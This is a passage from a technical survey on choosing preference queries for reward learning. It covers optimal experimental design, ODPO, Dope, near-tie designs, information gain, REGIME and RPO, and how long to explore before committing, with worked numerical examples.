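2. Compute zᵀV(π)⁻¹z for every pair, and find the pair with the largest value, g.
3. Shrink all the shares by a factor of 1 − γ and give the freed share γ to that pair. The γ that increases the determinant most is (g/d − 1)/(g − 1).
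4. Repeat until g is close enough to d.

In the example, equal shares give a worst-case value of g = 2.97, for detailed against standard. The best γ is 0.25, which raises that pair's share from 17% to 37% and lowers the others to 13%. Fast against detailed and fast-plus against standard are now tied for the worst case, with g at about 2.6. Moving 19% of the weight to the first of these pairs makes the second worse, and g rises to 2.85. The next step moves 23% to the second pair and lowers g to 2.36. The determinant has risen at every step, from 0.22 to 0.29, and eventually reaches 0.36. The procedure can't get stuck at a local peak, because the logarithm of the determinant is a concave function of the shares.

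The learner can also use the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem to decide when to stop improving the design. By the theorem, the smallest possible value of g is d, so when d = 2, a design with g = 2.36 needs at most 18% more queries than the best design. The learner can calculate this bound without knowing the best design.

Greedy selection is almost the same procedure. Adding one query to m earlier ones moves 1/(m + 1) of the weight to the most uncertain pair, so greedy selection is Frank-Wolfe with a preset step size. Each greedy choice also increases the determinant of V as much as any single query can, because adding z multiplies the determinant by 1 + zᵀV⁻¹z. For a long list of queries, computing the design first is better because it needs far fewer updates than there are queries.

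The shares must be converted to whole numbers of queries. Rounding up turns a budget of 200 into 72, 72 and 57 queries, one more than planned. For a design on d(d + 1)/2 pairs, rounding up adds at most that many queries, or 55 for ten features. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called ODPO, which starts Frank-Wolfe from equal shares on every pair and then rounds up. Frank-Wolfe can shrink a share but never to exactly zero, so ODPO as written queries every pair at least once. With 1,000 prompts and 12 replies to each, that is 66,000 queries regardless of the design. Starting from a small set of pairs that spans all the directions avoids the problem, as does dropping the tiny shares before rounding.

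### What a fixed list guarantees

Scheid and colleagues consider a company that has a large pool of prompts, with several replies to each, and must decide which pairs of replies to send to human raters. Their method, ODPO, computes a near-optimal design, sends out the whole list of pairs, fits the reward once by maximum likelihood, and then picks the reply with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. The analysis assumes the Bradley-Terry model and a linear reward, with feature and weight vectors of length at most 1.

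Under these assumptions, the simple regret on the worst prompt is at most of order d/√m, apart from logarithmic factors. One factor of √d comes from the error in the fitted weights, and the other comes from Kiefer-Wolfowitz, which makes √(zᵀV⁻¹z) at most about √(d/m). Doubling the number of features therefore requires about four times as many queries to keep the same bound. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the pool.

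They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The hard cases have rewards so small that m answers barely reveal the sign of each weight. The proof also covers learners that choose each query after seeing the previous answers, so adapting the queries can't improve the worst-case rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors. However, the constants in the two bounds are far apart, at 30 for the upper bound and e⁻⁵/4 (about 0.0017) for the lower bound. For 16 features, the upper bound on expected regret falls below 2, the largest regret possible under the assumptions, only after roughly 950,000 queries. The upper bound therefore shows how the required number of queries grows with d, but it is too loose to use for setting a query budget.

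The guarantee also depends on having the whole pool in advance. Scheid and colleagues show that if prompts arrive one at a time and the learner can make only one query for each, the regret may never shrink. For instance, every prompt but the last might offer replies that differ only in speed, while the last offers replies that differ only in length. The learner then gets only one answer about length, no matter how many it gets about speed.

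Mukherjee and colleagues extend the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem to questions in which a person ranks a list of K answers. Each question contributes several comparison vectors, and the design chooses among questions instead of pairs. A question's value is now the sum over its comparison vectors, and the smallest worst-case value is still d. Their algorithm, Dope, computes the D-optimal proportions, draws questions at random in those proportions, and fits the reward at the end. The assumptions are similar to those for ODPO, and for pairs the prediction error again shrinks as d/√m. They also prove that the chance of putting two answers in the wrong order eventually falls exponentially with the number of questions, and falls faster when the reward gap is larger.

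Unlike ODPO, Dope includes experiments. They compare it with uniform sampling, two simpler kinds of design, and APO, which always selects the pair with the greatest uncertainty. The last two columns show how many questions Dope needed to match the lowest ranking error the closest competing methods had reached by the end.

| Data | Questions | Answers per question | Features | Dope | Closest rivals |
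|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 400 | 4 | 36 | 60 | 100 |
| Nectar | 2,000 | 5 | 100 | 150 | 500 |
| Anthropic | 2,000 | 2 | 36 | 300 | 1,000 |

Nectar and Anthropic are public collections of questions with answers that people or models have ranked. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a linear reward to each collection and used it to simulate all the feedback in these experiments, so Dope's assumed model was exactly right. A threefold saving is encouraging, but it comes from the conditions that suit the method best. Only the Anthropic experiment used pairs.

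### Why the ideal design depends on the reward

All of these designs treat every answer as equally informative. With preferences this isn't true, because a near-certain answer reveals little about the size of the reward gap. The correct information matrix is

H(π, θ) = sum over pairs of π(z) × σ′(z · θ) × zzᵀ,

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, which is more than five times as large for a tie as for a gap of 3. But z · θ is the reward gap, which is what the learner is trying to find out. To compute the ideal list of questions, it would already need to know the answers.

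Suppose the company can ask only two queries, which test separate features. The true gap is 0.2 in the first, where the better reply wins 55% of the time, and 3 in the second, where it wins 95% of the time. A design that ignores σ′ splits the queries equally. To estimate both gaps with the same precision, the company should use 85% of its queries on the second. This takes about 41% fewer queries in total than an equal split that estimates both gaps at least as precisely.

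If the company only wants to know which reply is better in each pair, it should instead give most of its queries to the close pair. It takes about 10 queries to separate the gap of 3 from zero by two standard errors, and about 404 to separate the gap of 0.2, so the lopsided pair should get 2% of the queries. An equal split would need 808 queries instead of 414.

Mukherjee et al. and Scheid et al. deal with the first problem by replacing σ′ with its smallest possible value. When features and weights have length at most 1, no reward gap exceeds 2, so the slope σ′ is always between 0.105 and 0.25. Ignoring this variation can then multiply the number of queries needed for a given worst-case precision by at most 2.4. But if gaps can be as large as 5, the factor can be as high as 38.

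In a *two-stage plan*, the learner estimates the slopes first. It asks a small batch of queries using a design that does not depend on the reward, and fits a rough θ̂. It then computes a new design from H(π, θ̂) and commits to the resulting list of queries. Because the list depends only on the first batch of answers, people can answer the main batch all at once, and the conditions of the sharper error bound for logistic models are satisfied. The gain may be small when the gaps are small. Mukherjee and colleagues compared Dope with a more adaptive design and found that the extra adaptivity gave no benefit for pairs.

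### Spending queries on near-ties

*Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) addresses the second problem, that close pairs need more queries to order correctly. The goal is to learn a reward that puts every pair in the right order. Zhao and Jun consider both the width and the location of the confidence interval for each reward gap, whereas D-optimal and G-optimal designs consider only the width. For example, an estimate of 2 ± 1.5 is less precise than one of 0.1 ± 0.5, but it already shows which option is better because its interval excludes zero.

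Their ideal design therefore divides the uncertainty about each gap by the gap itself. It minimises the largest value of

zᵀH(π, θ)⁻¹z / (z · θ)²

over all pairs, and the smallest achievable value, ρ\*, measures how hard the problem is. In the example with two queries, ρ\* is about 103, and the 414 queries are four times that. (The four is the square of the two standard errors.)

Since θ is unknown, their algorithm approaches this design in steps. It first asks a warm-up batch of queries from a G-optimal design and fits a reward. In each round after that, it uses the latest estimate to compute a design that concentrates on pairs whose order is still in doubt, asks those queries, and refits. It then drops pairs with a clearly nonzero gap and doubles the required precision for the next round. Once no pairs are left, it asks all the queries from these rounds again and fits the final reward to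 the new answers alone.

The learner asks every question twice because the error bound holds only for a list fixed before the answers are collected. In the first pass, the learner uses the answers to decide what to ask next. It then repeats the finished list and relies on the new answers, which had no influence on the choice of questions.

Zhao and Jun prove that the final reward orders every pair correctly with probability at least 1 − δ. The main term in the number of queries is ρ\* times logarithmic factors, and if the gaps are bounded, no method with the same reliability can use fewer than a constant times ρ\* log(1/δ) queries. The other terms are a problem in practice because the warm-up formula has huge constants and requires a lower limit on the slope σ′, which the learner may not know. For 10 features, 100 pairs, a minimum slope of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, it requires about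 six million queries before the main rounds begin.

They also propose a much simpler greedy rule, which asks about the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the confidence interval − |estimated reward gap|.

For the two estimates above, this gives 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the rule picks the second pair. Choosing by width alone would pick the first. Zhao and Jun show how large the advantage can be in a case with d separate features, where every gap is 1 except for one small gap ε. Always asking about the widest interval takes on the order of d/ε² queries, because the learner keeps querying pairs that are already settled. Their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 20 features and ε = 0.1, separating every gap from zero by two standard errors takes about 32,000 queries if the learner spreads them evenly, and about 2,000 if it stops querying each pair once it is settled.

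### Results with language-model data

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on real preference labels from the Anthropic collection. They took features from a fixed language model, Gemma 2, and used the labels to learn only a linear reward on top of them. Each method chose 50 pairs at a time, and they averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five other methods. D-optimal selection did well at first but then improved slowly. *Uncertainty sampling*, which selects the pair with the estimated gap closest to zero, started slowly and nearly caught up. The greedy rule combines the two, because its first term favours poorly tested pairs and its second favours close ones. On Nectar, the greedy rule led early on, but uncertainty sampling later did about as well.

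D-optimal selection ignores how close each gap is to zero relative to its uncertainty, and this seems to explain its slowdown better than their claim that it ignores the labels. Their formula for it does depend on the labels, because it weights each past query by the slope at the current estimate.

A more accurate reward is useful only if it leads to better choices. Zhao and Jun generated eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts, used the learned reward to pick one reply per prompt, and scored the picks with two larger reward models. The greedy rule's picks scored higher than those of all five alternatives at each of three labelling budgets, though some of the confidence intervals included zero. Its lead over D-optimal selection was among the smallest, so a design that ignores near-ties may lose little when the goal is to choose a good reply.

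If two replies differ in reward by 0.01, separating them by two standard errors takes about 160,000 queries, but choosing the wrong one loses only 0.01 in reward. If both are worse than some third reply, their order doesn't matter. Ranking every pair correctly is a sensible goal when a reward will later train a language model, which may produce replies of any quality. A learner that will commit to one of a few known options should use its queries on comparisons that could meaningfully change the reward of the option it chooses.

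The algorithm with the guarantee has less experimental evidence behind it than the greedy rule. Zhao and Jun tested it only on synthetic data, with 100 pairs and 15 features. They replaced the long warm-up with 75 queries and fitted the reward to all the answers collected so far, so the proof doesn't cover the version they ran. After 20,000 queries, the algorithm had settled more pairs than any other method they tested. Uncertainty sampling, which asks about the pairs that seem closest, did far worse than the others. It kept asking about the 40 closest pairs, which all shared one direction besides that of the true reward, so the other directions went almost untested.

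### Choosing the most informative answer

A learner that is willing to wait for each answer can instead keep a probability distribution over the possible rewards and ask whichever question should narrow it most. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, use this approach to teach simulated robots. They measure uncertainty by entropy, and the *information gain* of a query is the expected fall in entropy once the answer arrives. An equivalent formula is easier to compute:

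information gain = entropy of the predicted answer − average entropy of the answer if the reward were known.

The second term matters because a person may answer inconsistently even when the learner knows the reward perfectly. If both answers are equally likely under every plausible reward, the learner can't predict the answer but would learn nothing about the reward from it.

Suppose the company has narrowed the weights for speed and length to (3, 2) or (3, 1), each equally likely. It can also show people the slow reply, whose features are (−1, 2).

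| Query | First option wins under (3, 2) | First option wins under (3, 1) | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, standard | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |
| Fast, detailed | 73% | 88% | 0.026 bits |
| Slow, standard | 73% | 27% | 0.160 bits |

The best query is the one where the two candidates disagree most, and it is about six times as informative as comparing fast with detailed. When little uncertainty remains, the information gain is roughly proportional to σ′(z · θ) times the variance of the reward gap. Maximising it is then close to greedy D-optimal selection with the correct slopes, so the two approaches differ most at the beginning, when uncertainty is greatest.

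Choosing questions one at a time is slow, because the learner has to update its distribution and solve a new optimisation problem after every answer. As a compromise, Biyik and colleagues propose choosing a batch of questions at once. The most informative questions tend to be nearly identical, so the questions in a batch have to be varied as well as informative.

People may also decline to answer. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, study surveys in which a question can offer more than two options. Longer questions may reveal more, but respondents may skip them, so the paper multiplies the information gain by the estimated chance of getting an answer. The method was tested only in simulations, which can't show how people's willingness to answer changes with question length.

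Information gain has a more basic flaw for a learner that will eventually commit, which is that it counts anything learned about the weights, even if it makes no difference to what the learner does. In the table, it favours the question about the slow reply. But the fast reply is the best of the four under both candidate rewards, so the answer can't change the company's choice.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal et al., 2024) addresses this by letting the designer define when two rewards count as similar. A function f(r, r′) might measure how closely two rewards agree on the ranking of trajectories, or whether they pick the same best option. The learner picks the query that maximizes how well two rewards drawn from its updated distribution would agree, on average over the possible answers. It can estimate this without redrawing rewards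 for every answer, by using one sample of rewards from its current distribution and weighting each pair by the probability that both would produce that answer. If f measures whether two rewards pick the same best reply, the company's two candidates already agree completely, so no further question is worth asking.

The rule also helps when people judge behaviour in one setting and the robot works in another. The designer can measure agreement on trajectories from the second setting while asking only about the first. In experiments with a synthetic task, a simulated assistive robot and text data, Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85% in learning transferable rewards, compared with choosing questions by information gain. The designer has to know roughly what the new setting will look like, because measuring agreement on unrepresentative trajectories would lead to questions about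 the wrong differences.

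## Choosing queries when the environment is also unknown

So far the learner has known all the options and could show people any pair of them. A robot learning a task usually doesn't know in advance what its actions will do, and it can show people a trajectory only if some policy produces it.

Suppose a robot has to clear four cups from a table and can follow one of three policies:

| Policy | What happens | Average cups cleared | Average cups broken |
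|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| One at a time | It clears two cups before time runs out | 2 | 0 |
| Stack | It clears all four, but a quarter of the time it drops and breaks them all | 3 | 1 |

To learn how much people mind broken cups, the learner needs a trajectory in which cups break. It can only run the stack policy until the robot drops them, and at first it doesn't know how often that happens. (*CRED* (2026) gets around this limit by letting the learner redesign the environment, so that more informative trajectories become possible.)

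The learner therefore has to learn both the reward and the *dynamics*, meaning how likely each action is to lead to each next situation. Only learning the reward takes people's time, because it can learn the dynamics alone, by acting and watching what happens.

### Exploring without a reward

Acting at random is a poor way to explore. If a robot must make 20 correct moves in a row to reach a shelf, with two options at each step, random moves will get it there about once in a million attempts. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) proposed a more systematic approach. The learner first explores with no reward at all. It then receives a reward function and has to find a good policy for it from the recorded data alone.

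For each state and time step, their algorithm sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, then runs an existing reinforcement learning algorithm to find policies that reach that state at that step. It then runs policies drawn at random from this collection, records which state follows each action, and uses the observed frequencies as its model of the dynamics.

The algorithm ignores situations that are nearly impossible to reach. This is safe because a situation that no policy reaches more than once in a million attempts hardly affects any policy's value. With 100 situations, 10 steps and a target accuracy of 0.1, the analysis can ignore any situation the robot reaches with probability below 5 in a million.

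The number of attempts grows as S²A/ε² for S situations and A actions, ignoring the number of steps. If the learner knew the reward from the start, the number would grow as SA/ε². With 100 situations, being ready for any reward therefore takes about 100 times as much exploration. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the extra factor of S in the worst case.

### REGIME step by step

REGIME combines this kind of exploration with preference queries:

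1. Explore without a reward and build a model of the dynamics. For every policy, the model's predictions must be accurate on average over the situations that policy visits.
2. Use the model to predict each policy's average features, φ(π), and set the information matrix V to λ times the identity matrix.
3. Find the two policies for which √(zᵀV⁻¹z) is largest, where z is the difference between their average features. Add zzᵀ to V, and repeat until there are N pairs.
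4. Run both policies in each pair and record the trajectories.
5. Ask people to label all N pairs.
6. Fit the reward weights by maximum likelihood.
7. Use the model to find the policy with the highest estimated reward, and commit to it.

Step 3 applies greedy selection by uncertainty to policies instead of replies. In the example with λ = 10, the squared uncertainty is 1.0 for "stack" against "wait", 0.4 for "one at a time" against "wait", and 0.2 for "stack" against "one at a time". REGIME picks the first pair, which halves its squared uncertainty to 0.5, and then picks it again. After 15 queries on this pair, "one at a time" against "wait" is equally uncertain. In the long run, each of the three pairs gets a third of the queries.

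The plan uses average features, but people see actual trajectories. On average, the stack policy clears one more cup than the one-at-a-time policy and breaks one more. No single query shows that difference, because people see two more cups cleared and none broken in three queries out of four, and two fewer cleared and four more broken in the fourth. Together, these comparisons test both weights, while the average difference would test only their sum. On average, actual trajectories reveal at least as much about the weights as the average features would, although an unlucky batch can reveal less.

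### How many labels REGIME needs

Zhan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within ε of the best if N is at least of order

λ κ² B² R² H⁴ d² log(1/δ) / ε²,

ignoring logarithmic factors, and if the model of the dynamics is accurate enough.

| Factor | Meaning | Effect on the number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Largest acceptable loss in total reward | Halving it multiplies the number by 4 |
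| d | Features per step | Doubling it multiplies the number by 4 |
| H | Steps in a trajectory | Doubling it multiplies the number by 16, or 32 once λ is included |
| κ | Largest inverse slope of the logistic function | Doubling it multiplies the number by 4 |
| B, R | Limits on the lengths of the weight and feature vectors at each step | The number grows with the square of each, and λ adds another R² |
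| λ | Starting value of V, at least 4HR² | The number grows in proportion |
| δ | Chance that the guarantee fails | The number grows only logarithmically |

The number of steps matters so much partly because REGIME allows different weights at each step, so a task with 10 steps and 5 features has 50 unknown weights. κ also tends to rise with trajectory length, so the growth can be much faster than the power of H alone implies.

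The size and complexity of the environment don't appear in the formula. Adding a thousand situations would make the dynamics harder to learn, but the robot would learn them without labels. As long as the reward uses the same features, people's answers still have to determine the same number of weights.

An earlier method by Pacchiano, Saha and Lee needs a label for every pair of trajectories because it learns the dynamics and the reward from the same rounds. According to Zhan and colleagues, both methods need (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² trajectories, but REGIME needs only κ²d²/ε² labels. These formulas leave out the limits B and R and the number of steps. With 100 situations (S), 4 actions (A), 5 features (d) and κ = 22, REGIME needs labels for about 6% of the pairs, if the unknown constants are equal.

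A second version, REGIME-lin, handles environments with too many situations to list, provided that the dynamics are linear in known features. To predict how much of a feature a policy will produce at a given step, it treats that feature as the reward at that step and estimates the policy's value, without building a full model. It collects the data with an exploration method based on *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020). The number of trajectories no longer depends on the number of situations, but it grows at least as fast as the fifth power of d.

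### From errors in the reward to a worse policy

The proof is easiest to follow when the dynamics are known. Let π\* be the best policy and π̂ the one REGIME chooses. The loss is the difference in their true rewards, (φ(π\*) − φ(π̂)) · θ. Under the estimated weights θ̂, π̂ is at least as good as π\*, so (φ(π\*) − φ(π̂)) · θ̂ is at most zero. Subtracting it from the loss gives

loss ≤ (φ(π\*) − φ(π̂)) · (θ − θ̂).

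An error in the weights therefore matters only if it affects the comparison between these two policies. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most the uncertainty about this pair, √(zᵀV⁻¹z), times the overall error in θ̂, measured in the V-norm.

The learner doesn't know π\* in advance, but it could have chosen the pair π\* and π̂ in any round of step 3. It always chose a pair at least as uncertain as this one, and a pair's uncertainty never rises as V grows. The final uncertainty about π\* and π̂ is therefore no larger than the average uncertainty of the chosen pairs when they were chosen.

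That average has to fall as queries accumulate, because each chosen pair multiplies the determinant of V by 1 plus the pair's squared uncertainty, and the determinant can't grow fast enough for many pairs to be very uncertain. The average is therefore at most √(2Hd log(1 + N/(Hd))/N). With 50 weights (Hd = 50), this limit is 0.23 after 10,000 queries and 0.13 after 40,000. REGIME can then act greedily on its estimate because it has already tested every comparison on which the final choice could depend.

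The error in θ̂ comes mainly from the randomness of people's answers and the difference between average and actual trajectories. If the dynamics are unknown, errors in the dynamics model add another term, which more exploration can make as small as necessary without more labels.

The stated bound is looser than it needs to be under this argument. The proof adds up the errors in θ̂, then replaces their sum with a much larger product. Keeping the sum gives a requirement of order (κ²H² + B²R²H⁴)d²/ε², so κ² no longer multiplies H⁴. With 10 steps, κ = 22 and B = R = 1, this requirement is over 3,000 times smaller than the stated bound, ignoring constants and logarithms.

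### Asking about single actions

Zhan and colleagues' REGIME-action adapts REGIME to comparisons of single actions. For each step h, the learner chooses pairs of policies much as REGIME does. It runs the first policy up to step h, draws one action from each policy, and asks which action is better. It fits separate weights for each step, and the final policy takes the action with the highest estimate in each situation.

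This method needs of order λκ²B²R²H²d²/ε² labels for each step, where λ no longer grows with H. The total over all H steps therefore grows as H³, compared with H⁵ for whole trajectories once λ is included. The larger reduction comes from κ, which falls from about 22,000 to 5 if a trajectory can be worth 10 but no single action can lose more than 1.

In exchange, the method assumes that the long-run advantage of each action is linear in the features. This is stronger than assuming a linear reward, because the advantage also depends on the dynamics. If the robot moves to a slippery floor, carrying a stack may become a bad choice even though people still value cups the same way. The old answers about actions would then be misleading, while a reward learned from trajectories would still apply.

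In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2022), Kong and Yang asked people an even simpler question, whether an action is good or bad in a given situation. Their learner explores without a reward, then picks the most informative situations and actions from its records to ask about. As in REGIME, the choice of questions doesn't depend on the answers, so people can label the whole list at once.

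Their bound on the number of labels doesn't depend on ε because the true reward is either 0 or 1, and the probability that people call an action good always differs from one half by more than some margin Δ. Once the learner determines whether this probability is above or below one half for each action, it has the exact reward, and improving the policy requires only more data about the dynamics. REGIME estimates rewards that can take any value, so some error always remains in its estimates.

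The number of labels grows as 1/Δ², so it takes 36 times as many labels when people are right 55% of the time (Δ is about 0.05) as when they are right 80% of the time (Δ is about 0.3). In a small simulation, Kong and Yang needed about 70 labels to get within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 without active selection. Getting within 0.01 took about 150. The looser target took fewer labels because a partly correct reward was good enough to meet it.

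### Replacing the search with random rewards

REGIME's theorem covers the number of labels and trajectories but not computing time, and step 3 can take far too long. With 2 actions to choose from in each of 10 situations at each of 20 steps, there are 2²⁰⁰ deterministic policies. Ordinary planning can handle this many by working backwards from the last step, because the total reward is a sum over steps. Uncertainty is not such a sum, because a policy's behaviour at one step affects how informative its behaviour is at another. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) points out that maximising uncertainty is intractable even when there are few situations and the dynamics are known.

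Their alternative, *randomised preference optimisation* (RPO), draws reward weights at random and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a good policy for them. The draws vary most in the directions that earlier trajectories covered least, so the resulting policies tend to explore those directions. The learner then runs the new policy and the previous one and asks a person to compare the two trajectories. In each round, the random reward has at least about an 8.5% chance of driving exploration as strongly as the most extreme plausible reward would.

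RPO has two versions. One centres the random weights on the current estimate, much like posterior sampling, and has cumulative regret of order √(κd³T) over T rounds. The other centres them on zero and is meant for finding a good final policy. Its policies may perform poorly during exploration, but it needs only about κd³/ε² queries to find one within ε of the best.

The version centred on zero can be run as a complete explore-then-commit method. The paper presents it as making one query per round, but the answers don't affect which trajectories it collects. A learner could therefore collect all the trajectories first, have them labelled together, and then compute the final policy.

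Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compare RPO's query count with (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² for REGIME, but that is the number of trajectories REGIME needs. REGIME needs only on the order of κ²d²/ε² labels. Ignoring constants and the number of steps, RPO therefore needs fewer labels only when κ is larger than d. RPO's main advantage is that it is computationally tractable, though it has to train a new policy in every round, which takes extra trajectories.

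### Asking in batches

A second algorithm, LRPO-OD, asks fewer questions and updates its estimate less often. It works like this:

1. Keep collecting pairs of trajectories, without asking about them, until the determinant of the information matrix has grown by a factor of 1 + C.
2. From this batch, repeatedly select the pair that would increase the determinant most, as in greedy D-optimal design. The same pair can appear more than once.
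3. Stop selecting when the determinant is as large as it would be if people had labelled every pair once, or when the selection is as large as the batch.
4. Ask people about the selected pairs, refit the reward, and use the new estimate to collect the next batch.

The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of T. With 10 features, C = 1 and the other constants set to 1, 10,000 rounds require at most about 100 batches. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that the regret has the same form as for RPO, up to a constant factor. They give no bound on the final policy for the batched algorithm. They also don't guarantee a large reduction in labels, since earlier work shows that regret of order √T can require a number of queries proportional to T in the worst case.

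The experiments used one simulated task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, with labels generated from the task's true reward. Each of the 10 runs had 30 rounds with 5 comparisons per round, so RPO used at most 150 labels per run. All the versions did about as well as a standard algorithm that saw the true reward 4.9 million times. LRPO-OD used the fewest labels, and in the regret version it also performed best. These results are promising, but the task is simple and no people took part.

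Another way to avoid the difficult search over policies is to optimise how often policies visit each situation. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, show that in an approximate version of the design problem, every local optimum is then also a global optimum. They solve it with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, in which each step is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The method can plan every query in advance, but it assumes known dynamics. That assumption is reasonable in their application, where the learner writes prompts for an image generator and each action adds a word or phrase.

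In one experiment, a language model simulated a user choosing among four images. The learned reward predicted about 60% of the simulated user's choices, compared with 25% for guessing, and accuracy stayed about the same with as few as 10 training episodes. With randomly chosen prompts, accuracy fell as the amount of training data decreased.

### What planning every query in advance gains and loses

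A finished list of queries lets many people label at once, and it also lets engineers retrain the policy or change its settings later without calling those people back.

Reusing the trajectories for several rewards can also save a lot of exploration. In the earlier comparison with 100 situations, the formula gives about 212,000 units of exploration and 12,000 units of labelling. If five groups of people want different things, REGIME explores once and collects five sets of labels, which takes about 60,000 units of labelling. A method that explores separately for each group would need over a million units of exploration.

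The drawback is that the learner keeps asking about behaviour that people have already shown they dislike. In the cup example, two thirds of REGIME's queries include the robot that does nothing, though a few answers would probably be enough to rule that policy out. The remaining choice is between "stack" and "one at a time". Judged by average features, the fixed list needs twice as many queries to test that choice as a learner that asks only about those two policies. The waste can be worse with more features. If a list tests 20 separate features equally but the good policies differ in only 4, it needs five times as many queries as a list restricted to those 4.

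Experiments with robots suggest that letting the answers guide exploration helps. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained several reward models on the same answers and sent a simulated robot arm towards behaviour for which the models predicted different rewards. This took less feedback than sending it towards unfamiliar situations. However, the robots received feedback throughout training, so the result shows the value of a better exploration signal but doesn't measure how much is lost overall by fixing the list of queries in advance.

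A learner can also skip questions whose answers it can already predict. The method in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) keeps a set of plausible rewards and asks about a trajectory only if those rewards give it different values. The number of queries then doesn't grow with the number of trajectories the reinforcement learning algorithm needs. But the learner can't list its queries beforehand, so someone has to be available to answer them as they arise.

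In many practical systems, only the start of exploration is separate from the questions. In the standard procedure of *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, the robot first seeks out new situations without any reward. It then alternates between asking people a batch of questions and improving its policy, so later questions can be about behaviour that earlier answers have already improved.

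## Deciding how long to explore

All the guarantees so far improve as the exploration budget m grows. For a learner that also serves customers, the best budget follows from the earlier formula for cumulative regret:

m × (average loss in an exploration round) + (T − m) × e(m),

where e(m) is the expected simple regret after m queries. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each exploration round costs 1 and that m is small compared with T. The learner then wants the m that minimises m + T × e(m), and the answer depends on how quickly e(m) falls.

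### When the loss is proportional to the error

The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) analyzes the case of two options whose rewards the learner can observe directly. After N observations of each, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average strays from its true value, implies that both averages are within √(2 log T/N) of the truth, except with negligible probability. If the learner commits to the worse option, that option must have had the higher average, so the true rewards differ by at most twice this margin. The loss per round after a wrong choice is therefore at most proportional to the estimation error.

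With comparisons, a linear reward and an optimal design, the uncertainty about the worst-tested pair is √(d/m), so take e(m) = √(d/m). Setting the derivative of m + T√(d/m) to zero gives

m = (T²d/4)^(1/3).

For T = 100,000 rounds and d = 10 features, the best number of queries m is about 2,900, and the regret is about 8,800. Both grow as T^(2/3), so ten times as many rounds require 4.6 times as many queries. At the best m, exploration always causes a third of the regret, and errors after committing cause the rest.

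The budget doesn't have to be exact. Asking half as many queries raises the regret by 11%, and asking twice as many raises it by 14%. The error formula matters more. If the learner chooses from a very large set of options, errors in many directions can add up, and the guarantee for ODPO has d/√m in place of √(d/m). The best budget is then about 6,300 queries, and the regret is about 18,900.

### When small errors cost little

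Sometimes an error in the estimate hardly affects the reward of the final choice. Suppose the company can adjust its replies continuously, and the possible feature vectors fill a circle of radius 1. The best reply lies on the edge of the circle, in the direction of θ. If the estimated direction is off by an angle a, the chosen reply loses a fraction 1 − cos a of the best reward, which is roughly a²/2 for small a. An error of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) reduces the reward by 0.5%, and an error of 0.2 radians reduces it by 2%.

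The loss is now proportional to the squared error, so e(m) = d/m. The learner minimises m + Td/m, which gives

m = √(Td).

With the same T and d as before, that means 1,000 queries and a regret of 2,000, half from exploring and half from committing. The number of queries and the regret both now grow as T^(1/2).

The result depends on the options having a curved boundary. If they filled a square, the best reply would be at a corner, and a small error in estimating a weight near zero could make the learner choose the wrong corner. The loss would again be proportional to the error. *Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2008) proves regret of order d√T for a policy that alternates between exploring and exploiting, provided the set of options is curved. For sets of other shapes, the paper warns that separating exploration from exploitation may not work, and it uses a method that explores continually.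 A penalty on the policy can also supply the curvature, and the regularised game of Lee and colleagues uses one to reach the same regime with comparisons.

In practice, the best budget also depends on the size of the reward, which the learner doesn't know. If θ is short, the options differ little, so exploring costs less but finding the right direction takes longer. Zhang, Hadiji and Combes (2025), in *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids*, solve this with a method that explores twice before committing. It observes rewards directly instead of comparisons:

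1. Try each direction in turn for d rounds, then 2d, then 4d, and so on. After each phase, estimate the length of θ from that phase alone, and stop once the estimate is at least three times its margin of error.
2. Explore for about dσ√T divided by the estimated length, where σ is the size of the noise.
3. Estimate θ from the second exploration phase and commit to the best option.

With ten features, σ = 1, T = 100,000 and a θ of length 1, the first step would typically end after a phase of 2,560 rounds. Each phase is twice as long as the last, so the phases up to and including that one total about 5,100 rounds. The second step takes about 3,100 more, so finding out how long to explore can take longer than the exploration itself.

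Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on its worst-case regret by more than a constant factor. However, the constant is large, and in this example their upper bound is about 800,000, although the regret can't exceed 200,000. Their simulations are more encouraging, and the method ran about 100,000 times faster than a well-known alternative that never stops exploring, because that alternative has to solve a hard optimisation problem in every round.

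### When the learner knows the gap

Suppose the company has only two replies, and it knows that one of them wins 60% of comparisons but not which one. The gap Δ, measured from one half, is 0.1. After m queries, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the worse reply has won more often to exp(−2mΔ²). The company can make this chance as small as 1/T by asking

m = log T / (2Δ²)

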